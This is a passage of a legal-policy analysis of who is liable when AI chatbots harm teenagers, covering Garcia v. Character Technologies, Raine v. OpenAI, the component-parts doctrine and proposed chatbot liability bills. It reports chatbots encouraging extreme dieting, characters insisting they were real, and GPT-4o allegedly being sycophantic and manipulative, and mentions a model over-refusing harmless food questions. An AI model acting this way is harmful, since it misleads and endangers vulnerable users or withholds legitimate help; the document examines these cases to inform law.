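Under strict product liability, as under the EU directive, a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas it is liable for negligence only if it did not. Families usually bring both claims in case one fails.

A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks a proper warning. Courts use two main tests for design. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and usually consider whether a safer design was practical.

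| | Strict product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the family must prove | The company supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the injury | The company owed the teenager a duty of care and broke it, and this caused the injury |
| Case against the app builder | The companion encouraged extreme dieting, and teen-safety instructions would have made it safer | The builder told the companion never to lecture, never asked for the user's age and had no filter for dieting |
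| Case against the model provider | The model gave harmful answers far more readily than a competitor's | The provider could have tested for this, then fixed it or warned builders |
| Likely reply | The app is a service, or the family is really complaining about words | The company took ordinary precautions and could not have foreseen this injury |

The hospital stay helps the family under both claims, because courts are much more reluctant to award damages for distress without physical injury.

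### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered claims against both an app company and a technology supplier. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023, when the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. As he withdrew from family life and sport, his parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

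The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case at the start. A judge considering such a motion treats the plaintiff's factual claims as true and decides only whether they could plausibly make the defendant liable. The court therefore did not decide what the companies had done.

#### Is the app a product?

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. A long line of cases supported it, in which courts had refused to apply product liability to ideas, including those in video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But another Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

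The court in *Garcia* allowed product claims over defects in the app's design, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The court accepted that the conversations might have caused the harm, but reasoned that these defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

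This distinction helps the family's claim against the study app's builder, because they could rely on the same design faults as under the EU directive.

It suits a claim against the model provider less well, because a flaw in a model's training shows up only in the words the model writes. The provider could argue that a complaint about the model's encouraging answers is about expression. The family would have to reply that training is a design process, and that it objects to how the model behaves in general, not to the opinions in one answer.

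California courts have disagreed on similar questions about social media platforms. In 2023 a state judge in Los Angeles ruled that the platforms weren't products but let negligence claims against them continue. The same year, a federal judge in the state allowed product liability claims over particular features of such platforms. A family suing in California would therefore be unwise to rely on strict liability alone.

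#### Are its answers protected speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. The court let Character Technologies raise its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. It thought the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. The court drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

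FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" in its case summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force, because people read chatbots' answers for information and ideas, and it isn't obvious that their right to do so depends on whether a human wrote each sentence. But even if a later court protects the answers as speech, it could still allow claims about age checks or parental warnings.

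The study app's builder might have a better speech defence than Character Technologies did, because a person wrote the instruction to be supportive and never lecture, which looks more like a human choice about what to express. But the builder would have to base that defence on the instruction, which is also the strongest evidence of its fault.

#### What survived against the app company

The court dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It held that the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough under Florida law and that the companies hadn't directed it at Garcia herself. Her claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment continued.

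On negligence, the court found no support for Garcia's argument that controlling an app created the kind of duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody. It relied instead on a broader Florida rule, under which the defendants had to take precautions because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk of harm that they could control.

The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers. The parent in the study-app case could make a similar claim about the companion tab. The deception claim rested partly on characters that insisted they were real people.

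#### Why Google stayed in the case

According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character Technologies. Google did not run Character.AI, but it later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders.

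Garcia argued that Google had made a component part of the app. The court said it wouldn't be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. The court found these allegations sufficient.

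Her other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of another party's wrongdoing and substantial help in committing it. The court pointed to internal Google research on LaMDA's dangers as possible evidence of knowledge. It also thought Google's help could be substantial because Google had tailored its cloud services to this customer. By contrast, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter in 2023, partly because the Islamic State had used the platform on the same terms as everyone else.

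The inference about knowledge is the weakest part of the ruling. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court couldn't yet consider evidence that Google or Character Technologies had fixed the earlier problems. Knowing that a model was risky in 2021 is also not the same as knowing that another company's app was defective two years later. Google disagreed with the whole ruling and told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

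Character.AI ran on Character Technologies' own model, not one rented through an API. Google allegedly contributed earlier research and computing power and had a close business relationship with the company. Under the 2024 licence, Google paid for the start-up's model, whereas in a normal API contract the app builder pays the model provider. *Garcia* therefore shows that a court may keep a supplier in a case, but it offers little guidance on a provider that sells standard access to thousands of customers.

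#### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. The terms weren't immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

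The agreement came before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied part of it. The court also never reconsidered the speech question with a full set of evidence. Without knowing the terms, other companies can't tell how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost, which would have been the most useful fact for a builder and a provider facing a joint claim.

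### Section 230 when two companies produce an answer

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a person usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. The court did not rule on Section 230 in the *Garcia* order.

The litigation against social media companies in Los Angeles shows how plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 immunity. The *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) describes Section 230 as protecting services from liability for publishing third-party content. *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg) reports that the judge later said it applies only if plaintiffs try to hold a company liable for "allowing that content to exist". They can still sue over the platform's own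 design or operation. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the court rejected the companies' Section 230 defence again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial.

A chatbot company has a weaker claim to immunity than a social network because its own system writes the harmful words. This is slightly more complicated when the app builder rents the model from a provider, since each company could say that the other provided the answer. The builder could argue that the provider's model wrote every word, and the provider could reply that the model was following the builder's instructions and answering the teenager's questions.

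These arguments probably fail for both companies. Under Section 230, anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as a source of it, so both companies can be sources of the same answer. A builder that only displayed another company's chatbot, with no instructions of its own, would have a better defence, but the study app's builder did much more than that.

### *Raine* and other suits against OpenAI

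*Raine v. OpenAI* is simpler because one company made both the model and the app. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became the 16-year-old's "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the dangerous conversations because it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

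If OpenAI had only supplied the model, it could have argued that the app builder should have installed those controls. Its main defence in *Raine* is instead about causation. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

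Both companies in the study-app case could make a similar argument if the teenager had already been restricting her food. That argument wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim, because a defendant can be liable for making an existing illness worse. The family would need both evidence about the chatbot and medical evidence of how her eating changed after the conversations began.

*Raine* is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, in which one judge handles the questions that many lawsuits share. The California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order of February 3 lists it among the coordinated cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases at the time, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 by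 December 1, 2026. OpenAI argues that product liability law doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that OpenAI made the product defective by putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

Several of the suits concern teenagers. Seven suits filed in November 2025, including one over the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. He had begun using ChatGPT partly for schoolwork, and his family says it later became a kind of philosophy mentor.

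The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued both OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). The case could test how far responsibility extends beyond the company that runs the chatbot, but it involves adults, and Microsoft wasn't a small app builder renting a model.

Other suits concern what OpenAI knew. Families of people hurt or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but failed to report it, according to Michigan Public (2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The study app's model provider would make a similar argument about a user whose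 age it never received. However, the Florida suit is over a user's attack on other people, whereas the study app's teenager was hurt by advice addressed to her.

### When the supplier of a part must pay

The component-parts doctrine limits when the supplier of a part is liable for an injury caused by another company's product. The rationale is that a company that makes electrical switches, for example, can't be expected to inspect every machine that contains one. The doctrine doesn't limit the liability of the company that makes the finished product.

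Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* sets out the doctrine. The Restatement is a scholarly summary of the law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under the test that the court in *Garcia* drew from it, a family can win against the supplier in either of two ways:

- **Defective part:** the part was itself defective, and that defect caused the injury.
- **Participation in the design:** the supplier substantially took part in integrating the part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury.

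The supplier of a part that isn't defective can therefore be liable only if it helped design the product that uses the part. Whether or not the model is defective, the family would first have to persuade the court that a model accessed through an API is a product.

#### Was the model itself defective?

The provider would compare its model to a non-defective switch in a badly designed machine, because the model gave harmful answers far less often in the hypothetical replay when the builder's prompt was removed.

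The family's best evidence is that another provider's model, given the same history and prompt, produced harmful answers 10% of the time, compared with 62% for this one. The family can argue that this model was defective because its safeguards failed when a customer instructed it to be supportive and never lecture. A provider should expect such instructions, and the other model's results show that a safer design was practical.

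The comparison also helps the family prove causation, since a better model would have prevented most of the harmful answers. The builder's prompt was a cause too, but an injury can have more than one legal cause.

The provider could reply that the other model was newer, cost much more, or was less useful because it refused so many harmless questions about food. These are legitimate objections under the risk-benefit test. If none held up, the family would have a reasonable case that the model was defective.

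#### Did the provider help design the app?

The second way to win is much harder against an ordinary API provider. The study app's builder opened an account, read the documentation and wrote its own prompt. The *Garcia* order cites a case in which a supplier designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn, and the court still didn't consider that substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars. A provider that publishes general advice on system prompts is far less involved than that supplier was.

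The result could be different if the provider's engineers had written the companion's persona or trained a special version of the model for it. The family would then need to prove only that the provider had helped turn the model into a defective companion, even if the model was not defective on its own.

The family might also use the argument about Google's chips, because the companion couldn't run without the provider's computers. But almost every customer of a hosted model depends on its provider in this way, so the argument would put hardly any limit on the second test. A later court would probably give more weight to Google's alleged contributions to the app's design, which a standard API contract doesn't involve. *Garcia* is also a trial court's ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts.

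This part of the doctrine gives providers a reason not to help make apps safer. A provider that helps a customer redesign a dangerous companion app is more exposed to liability for it than one that only collects fees. Asking builders whether they serve minors probably wouldn't count as substantial participation, but a cautious lawyer might advise against getting much more involved than that.

Aiding and abetting would be even harder to prove. The provider offers the same service to everyone, as Twitter did, and probably had no actual knowledge of the companion's advice. A parent's warning could give the provider that knowledge, but the family would still have to show that the provider gave substantial help.

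#### Later modification

A supplier can often defend itself by showing that someone else substantially changed its product after sale, at least if the supplier couldn't reasonably have foreseen the change. The study app's model provider would argue that the system prompt was such a change. This argument is weak because the prompt didn't change the model's internal settings, and the provider sells the ability to write system prompts as a feature.

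Fine-tuning makes the defence stronger, especially if the builder removed safeguards on purpose. It is strongest for the maker of an open-weight model when a builder has removed the model's refusals. Even then, the family could argue that the maker knew how easily people do this. A court would have to decide whether the maker is responsible for a change it foresaw, or whether the builder's deliberate act matters more.

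#### Misuse

The provider could argue that the teenager or the builder misused the model, but that defense would be weak if the misuse was foreseeable. Teenagers often ask chatbots about their bodies, and a provider whose usage policy bans promoting unhealthy dieting to minors has plainly anticipated the danger.

The builder's breach of that policy is more useful to the provider, because it could show that the builder ignored a clear rule, and a jury might then assign the builder more of the blame. But if the provider rarely checks whether builders comply, the rule is poor evidence that it expected them to.

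In many states, a court can reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault. Courts generally compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of similar age and experience. A court would probably reduce a 15-year-old's award little or not at all for trusting an AI companion built to be supportive.

#### A knowledgeable intermediary

Suppliers often can't warn the end users of their products. Many courts therefore let a supplier rely on an intermediary, such as a manufacturer that already knows the danger or can pass on a warning. The model provider can't put a notice on the study app's screen, so it would argue that warning the builder was enough.

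The provider's defence depends on what it told the builder and on whether relying on the builder was reasonable. A provider that says only that developers know their own products best hasn't told the builder that the model becomes less safe over long conversations about food. A small study-app company also knows less about the model than the provider does, so it isn't much of an expert. A large health company with its own psychiatrists would be a more convincing intermediary.

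A specific warning would put the provider in a much better position. If it had told builders that the model often encouraged restrictive eating when instructed not to lecture, and had supplied a safer prompt, a builder that ignored this would look far more careless. But the defence mainly applies to failure-to-warn claims, so the family could still argue that the provider should have fixed the model. US law still gives providers a reason to share their test results, though it doesn't impose the EU's general duty to inform builders.

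### The argument for negligence

The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects how the two companies share responsibility. Under strict liability, the builder is liable for a defect in the finished app even if the defect came from the provider's training and the builder could not have found it. Under negligence, each company is liable for its own carelessness. A builder that tested its app carefully but missed a rare flaw in the model could therefore lose under strict liability and win under negligence.

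*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, argues that negligence is the better main standard for companies that develop and release foundation models. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that most earlier legal scholarship on AI takes the opposite view, but much of it concerned narrower systems such as self-driving cars. A foundation model can be a conversation partner, a tool or an agent acting on its own, and negligence is flexible enough to cover all three.

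Negligence also takes better account of benefits that a provider can't charge for. A provider earns perhaps a fraction of a cent when its model persuades a teenager to see a doctor, though the benefit to her may be enormous. If it had to pay for every injury while earning so little from the benefits, it might withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can weigh those benefits when it decides whether the provider took reasonable precautions.

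Ramakrishnan sees gaps in product liability too, including for open-source releases and models that developers use only inside their own companies. Product liability's focus on consumers also suits AI models poorly, because a model can hurt people who never bought or used it.

The article proposes two changes to negligence law. It argues that courts should let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. For the study app, this could matter if the teenager had suffered severe distress but never needed a hospital.

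Courts should also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, or does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the family could take its case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help a family that can't afford to investigate how a provider trained its model. The doctrine works best when one company controls the whole chatbot. In the study-app case, the provider would blame the builder's prompt for the malfunction, so the family would still need the replay.

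The strongest objection to a negligence standard is that it leaves some injured people without compensation. A provider could run every sensible test and still release a model that harms a few of its millions of teenage users. Strict liability would make the company that profits from the model pay for those injuries and spread the cost across its customers. That seems fairer to the injured child, although it gives less weight to the teenagers the model helps.

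Negligence is also harder to prove when good practice changes every few months. A family would need an expert to testify about what a reasonable provider was doing on the release date, and the provider holds most of the evidence. The malfunction doctrine would make this easier, but only for the clearest failures. Several weeks of answers praising skipped dinners should probably qualify, but a single such answer might not.

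In design cases, strict liability and negligence are more alike than their names suggest. Weighing a design's risks against its benefits is similar to asking whether a reasonable company would have chosen it. Much of the practical difference is in who is liable for a flaw in a component that another company supplied, and on that question negligence is more favorable to small builders.

Under either standard, fear of lawsuits can still discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' dangers, which is Ramakrishnan's biggest worry. For example, the Tumbler Ridge suits rely on the claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account, so another company might conclude that it is safer to flag less. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check whether developers are investigating and reducing risks properly. Such a body could make the study app's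 provider test its model on long conversations about food, even if the results might later help a family sue.

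## Proposals to fix the division of liability by statute

Courts could take years to decide whether a rented model is a product and how far its supplier is liable for another company's app. Legislators and advocacy groups have drafted bills that would settle these questions sooner. The bills differ mainly in which company the family of the 15-year-old could sue.

### Bills that make the app builder answer

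The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) would put liability on a chatbot's "proprietor". The bill's first version defined a proprietor as a business that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, and excluded "third-party developers that license their chatbot technology to a proprietor". A proprietor could not disclaim liability if the chatbot gave materially misleading or harmful information that caused financial loss or other demonstrable harm. It could avoid liability by correcting the information and substantially curing the harm within 30 days of notice.

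The 30-day rule suits an airline chatbot that misstates a refund policy, because the airline can pay the refund, but the builder of a study app can't undo a hospital stay. The first version of the bill also covered only organisations with more than 20 employees. Since the bill already excluded the model provider, it would have applied to neither company if the study app's builder had 15 employees.

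The New York Senate's counterpart to the Assembly bill adds age checks, parental consent for companion chatbots, and strict liability if a minor self-harms after the company neglected those safeguards, according to *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, an analysis by the digital-rights group Public Knowledge. The Assembly bill was in committee at the start of 2026. The Senate version went to committee on January 7 and had received no vote by June, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*.

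The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), or SB3368, excludes licensing developers in almost the same words but has no minimum number of employees. It is also stricter on companion chatbots, whose proprietors must use commercially reasonable methods to find out whether a user is a minor and, if so, get a parent's consent. A proprietor that fails to do this is strictly liable if a minor self-harms partly because of the companion.

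The study app's builder never tried to learn anyone's age, so the family's case would depend on whether extreme dieting counts as self-harm, which the bill doesn't define. The bill would give the family no new claim against the model provider, even if it had trained its model badly. But unlike Idaho's chatbot law, the bill doesn't expressly protect the model's developer, so the family could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Senator Sue Rezin introduced the bill on February 4, 2026, and it will expire in January 2027 if the current General Assembly doesn't pass it.

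### The AI LEAD Act and the model developer

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in the U.S. Senate in 2025. It would let people sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect.

A "deployer", a company that uses or operates the AI system, would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or "intentionally misuses" it contrary to its intended use. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case, as long as the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement.

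In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car injures a child, and asked why AI should be different. The comparison works well for ChatGPT, which has one maker, but the study app has two, and the bill's definitions don't clearly distinguish between them.

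The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system broadly enough to include an application, and a developer as anyone who designs, codes or produces such a system. The study app's builder designed the companion, so it could be both the deployer of the model and the developer of the companion. The family could then sue it as a developer without proving any modification or misuse. On this reading, the bill protects app builders much less than it first appears to.

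If a court treated the builder only as a deployer, the result would depend heavily on the model provider's terms. Public Knowledge describes a substantial modification as a change that the developer did not authorise or anticipate. Model providers invite customers to write system prompts, so telling the model never to lecture probably wouldn't qualify. Building a study app for minors on Google's Gemini API might count as misuse, because the builder would knowingly break Google's ban on apps for minors, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic allow such apps.

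Under the bill, a product's market counts as evidence of its intended use only if the developer hasn't specified one. This would give every provider a reason to narrow its terms, since a sentence banning minors could shift liability to the builder. Courts should consider the market even when the developer has specified a use. Otherwise, a provider could sell to study apps for years and then claim after an injury that it never intended that use.

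The bill would also strike out contract terms between a developer and a deployer that waive rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. That would probably defeat the arbitration clauses and 12-month fee caps in current API terms. It might not defeat the indemnity, which makes the builder repay what the provider owes the family rather than limiting the amount owed. Unless the bill explicitly barred such indemnities, OpenAI could pay the family $900,000 in the earlier invented example and then demand the money from the small company the bill was meant to relieve.

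The bill would help young people in particular by having courts presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18, and by generally pausing the four-year deadline for suing during childhood. It would also apply to injuries that happened before it passed, which raises due process and fairness concerns, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, and had not moved by June 2026, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

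### Proposals that make both companies answer

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, gives separate duties to operators, such as app builders, and developers, such as model providers. Operators must take reasonable care to protect minors from harms that include eating disorders. Developers must design their systems, and supply documentation and tools, so that operators can meet that duty. If the model provider knew that its model became less safe in long conversations about food, it would have to give the study app's builder the means to deal with that.

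The bill also addresses how a provider would know that a user is a minor. An operator *or developer* would have actual knowledge of this if the user typed her age or school grade into the chat. A teenager using a homework app will probably mention her grade eventually, and the provider's computers process that message. The provider would have to scan for such remarks across all its customers, but it wouldn't need an app store's signal or a birth date.

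The strictest clause makes an operator or developer liable for any actual injury it caused a user, even if it took all reasonable care and no safer design existed. This seems to include the model provider, since the bill defines a developer to include anyone who trains the "underlying model". But the clause applies to a company that "makes a covered AI chatbot available to the general public", and the provider could argue that only the builder does so. The same phrase keeps most model providers outside the state chatbot laws. Naming the supplier of the underlying model in the clause would remove the doubt.

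The bill would require a chatbot to pass a safety evaluation before launch, conducted by a state-assigned expert whom the operator doesn't pay directly. The tests would have to include long conversations with simulated minors. They would examine the study app's model and system prompt together, which a provider's own tests don't do. However, any substantive change to the underlying model would require a new evaluation, so one update by a large provider could mean that hundreds of apps need new evaluations at once. The bill would be more workable if evaluators tested the shared model once and then tested only what each builder had added.

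The suggested penalties would also be severe for a small company. They start at $7,500 per affected child for a negligent violation, so the minimum for the 2,000 young Californians assumed earlier would be $15 million. The bill is only a template until a legislature adopts it, and the amounts are in brackets for each state to change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, requiring them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would also have to test for such harm and publish the results. They would be liable only if they were at fault. The group points out that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

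### Strict liability for chatbot providers

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. According to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, legislators introduced it on October 5, 2026. An Assembly committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. It has moved further in recent months than the New York bill or the AI LEAD Act did in the periods that trackers covered.

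Supporters say the bill is based on a template, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), by Winters, Williams and Bouffard, who work for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The three borrowed existing legislative language where they could and tried to write a bill that would survive constitutional challenges. More than 70 organisations endorsed the template, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open.

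The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), or HB5044, would require a "chatbot provider" to ensure that the use of its chatbot doesn't injure a user. The provider would be strictly liable for any such injury, even if it took all reasonable care or "did not directly distribute the chatbot to the user". Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced the bill six days after SB3368 was introduced.

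The study app's builder would very probably count as a chatbot provider, because it offers the companion under its own name. The family could cite the wording on indirect distribution to argue that the company behind the model also counts as one. That company would reply that it supplied a model and that the companion was never "its chatbot".

### What California has already settled

California has enacted a narrower rule. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or pointing to someone else's fault.

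Under AB 316, neither company in the study-app case can defend itself by treating the model as an independent wrongdoer. They can still blame each other, so the act does little to settle how liability is divided between them. The Future of Life Institute bill has a broader version of this rule that also bars the defence that a chatbot acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

The table compares what each measure would mean for the study app, assuming that it applied.

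| Measure | App builder | Model provider | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York A222 | Can't disclaim liability; exempt with 20 or fewer employees under the first version | Excluded | In committee when last recorded |
| Illinois SB3368 | Strictly liable if the dieting counts as self-harm | Excluded | Introduced February 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable if a court treats it as the companion's developer; otherwise probably dismissed | Liable for careless design, poor warnings or a defect | In Senate committee when last recorded |
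| Future of Life Institute model bill | Liable without fault | Must equip the builder; perhaps liable without fault | Template |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal | Liable if careless | Liable if careless | Proposal to Congress |
| New Jersey A5607 | Open to product liability claims | Depends on who counts as a chatbot provider | In Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| California AB 316 | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | In force |

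### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Supporters of these measures appeal to control, knowledge and profit, but each of these can be a reason to hold either company liable. The builder controls the prompt and knows its audience, while the provider controls the training and knows the model better. Both companies profit, though unequally. In the earlier example, the provider earned only $24,000 a year from the builder, but it also earns money from thousands of others.

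Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should be just and should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. This reasoning underlies the least-cost-avoider principle, since a party that has to pay for accidents will take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents.

The principle is clear when one party's precaution is enough, but in the study-app case both companies can reduce the danger, and the cheapest result requires both to act. **The following figures are invented.** They use the harmful-answer rates from the earlier replay and assume that each percentage point costs $1,000 a year in injuries. Rewriting the prompt costs the builder $2,000 a year. This app's share of the provider's cost to make the model as safe as its competitor is $2,500.

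| Who takes precautions | Harmful answers | Cost of precautions | Cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | $0 | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| Builder only | 9% | $2,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| Provider only | 10% | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| Both | 3% | $4,500 | $3,000 | $7,500 |

If a statute must make only one company liable, it should be the builder. But the provider would then pay for no injuries and have no legal reason to spend the $2,500 that would prevent another $6,000 of harm. A law that made only the provider liable would leave the builder's prompt in place and cost even more.

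Splitting liability can give both companies enough reason to take precautions if each share is large enough. Suppose each company pays half. The provider's $2,500 precaution then saves it $3,000, and the builder's $2,000 precaution saves it $3,500, so both act. If the provider pays only 20%, its precaution saves it just $1,200, so it doesn't act. In this example, any provider share between about 42% and 71% would give both companies enough reason to act. Legislators therefore don't have to find the exactly correct split, which a replay can't determine.

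Negligence law can produce the same precautions without dividing liability. If courts expect both companies to take precautions, each can avoid liability by taking its own. Families then bear the remaining $3,000 of injuries, whereas strict liability would make the companies pay for them.

The companies could also solve the problem by contract. A builder that had to pay for every injury would gain $6,000 from a safer model, so it should be willing to pay the provider for one or switch to a competitor. This is the best argument for the New York and Illinois approach, because builders' choices would then push providers to make safer models. Contracting works for a large health company that can test models and negotiate. The builder of a small study app accepts the standard terms and may not know which model handles eating disorders best, so it needs published test results or a direct duty on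 the provider.

### Objections from open developers, start-ups and industry

Public Knowledge argues that the AI LEAD Act puts too much of the burden on developers, especially those that release open models. Open-model developers have little control over who adapts their models, and small teams often lack the money or insurance to defend a lawsuit. OpenAI could treat an occasional judgment as a nuisance, but a volunteer project might have to close after one. The group fears that only companies able to afford liability would keep developing AI. It would hold deployers responsible when they alter models in harmful ways.

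Parts of this criticism overstate the bill's burden on developers. The bill generally makes the injured person prove that a safer design was available, but Public Knowledge writes that developers must prove they adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. The bill also limits strict liability to foreseeable uses and misuses, and a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused "solely" by a substantial modification.

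The word "solely" still leaves developers of open models exposed to liability. If a model already gave some harmful answers and a builder stripped out its refusals, the original defect and the modification might both have contributed to the harm. It would be fairer to judge the developer by what it could do before release, such as testing the model and publishing its weaknesses, and to hold the builder liable for deliberately removing safeguards. A company as large as Meta could reasonably bear more of the remaining cost than a few volunteers, because it can afford insurance and more testing.

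Start-ups object to the cost of compliance, as the American Innovators Network did over California's SB 1119. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) replies that reasonable care depends on the circumstances, so a court is unlikely to expect as much from a small start-up as from a huge AI company. Nonnecke, who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that safety rules didn't ruin the car or toy industries and that crash ratings led carmakers to compete on safety.

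The reply about reasonable care is persuasive for a duty of care but doesn't apply to strict liability. Illinois's SB3368 offers a partial compromise: it would require the attorney general to consider a company's size, money and technical ability when deciding what methods the company must use to check ages and detect self-harm. That is better than New York's original exemption for small organisations, because an app from a company with 15 employees can hurt a child just as badly.

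Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues more broadly against regulatory overreach in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent harms show a need for regulation, but argues that lawmakers are copying failed social media rules, including universal age checks, content restrictions and bans, which would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, digital literacy, industry standards and targeted rules for conversations about suicide.

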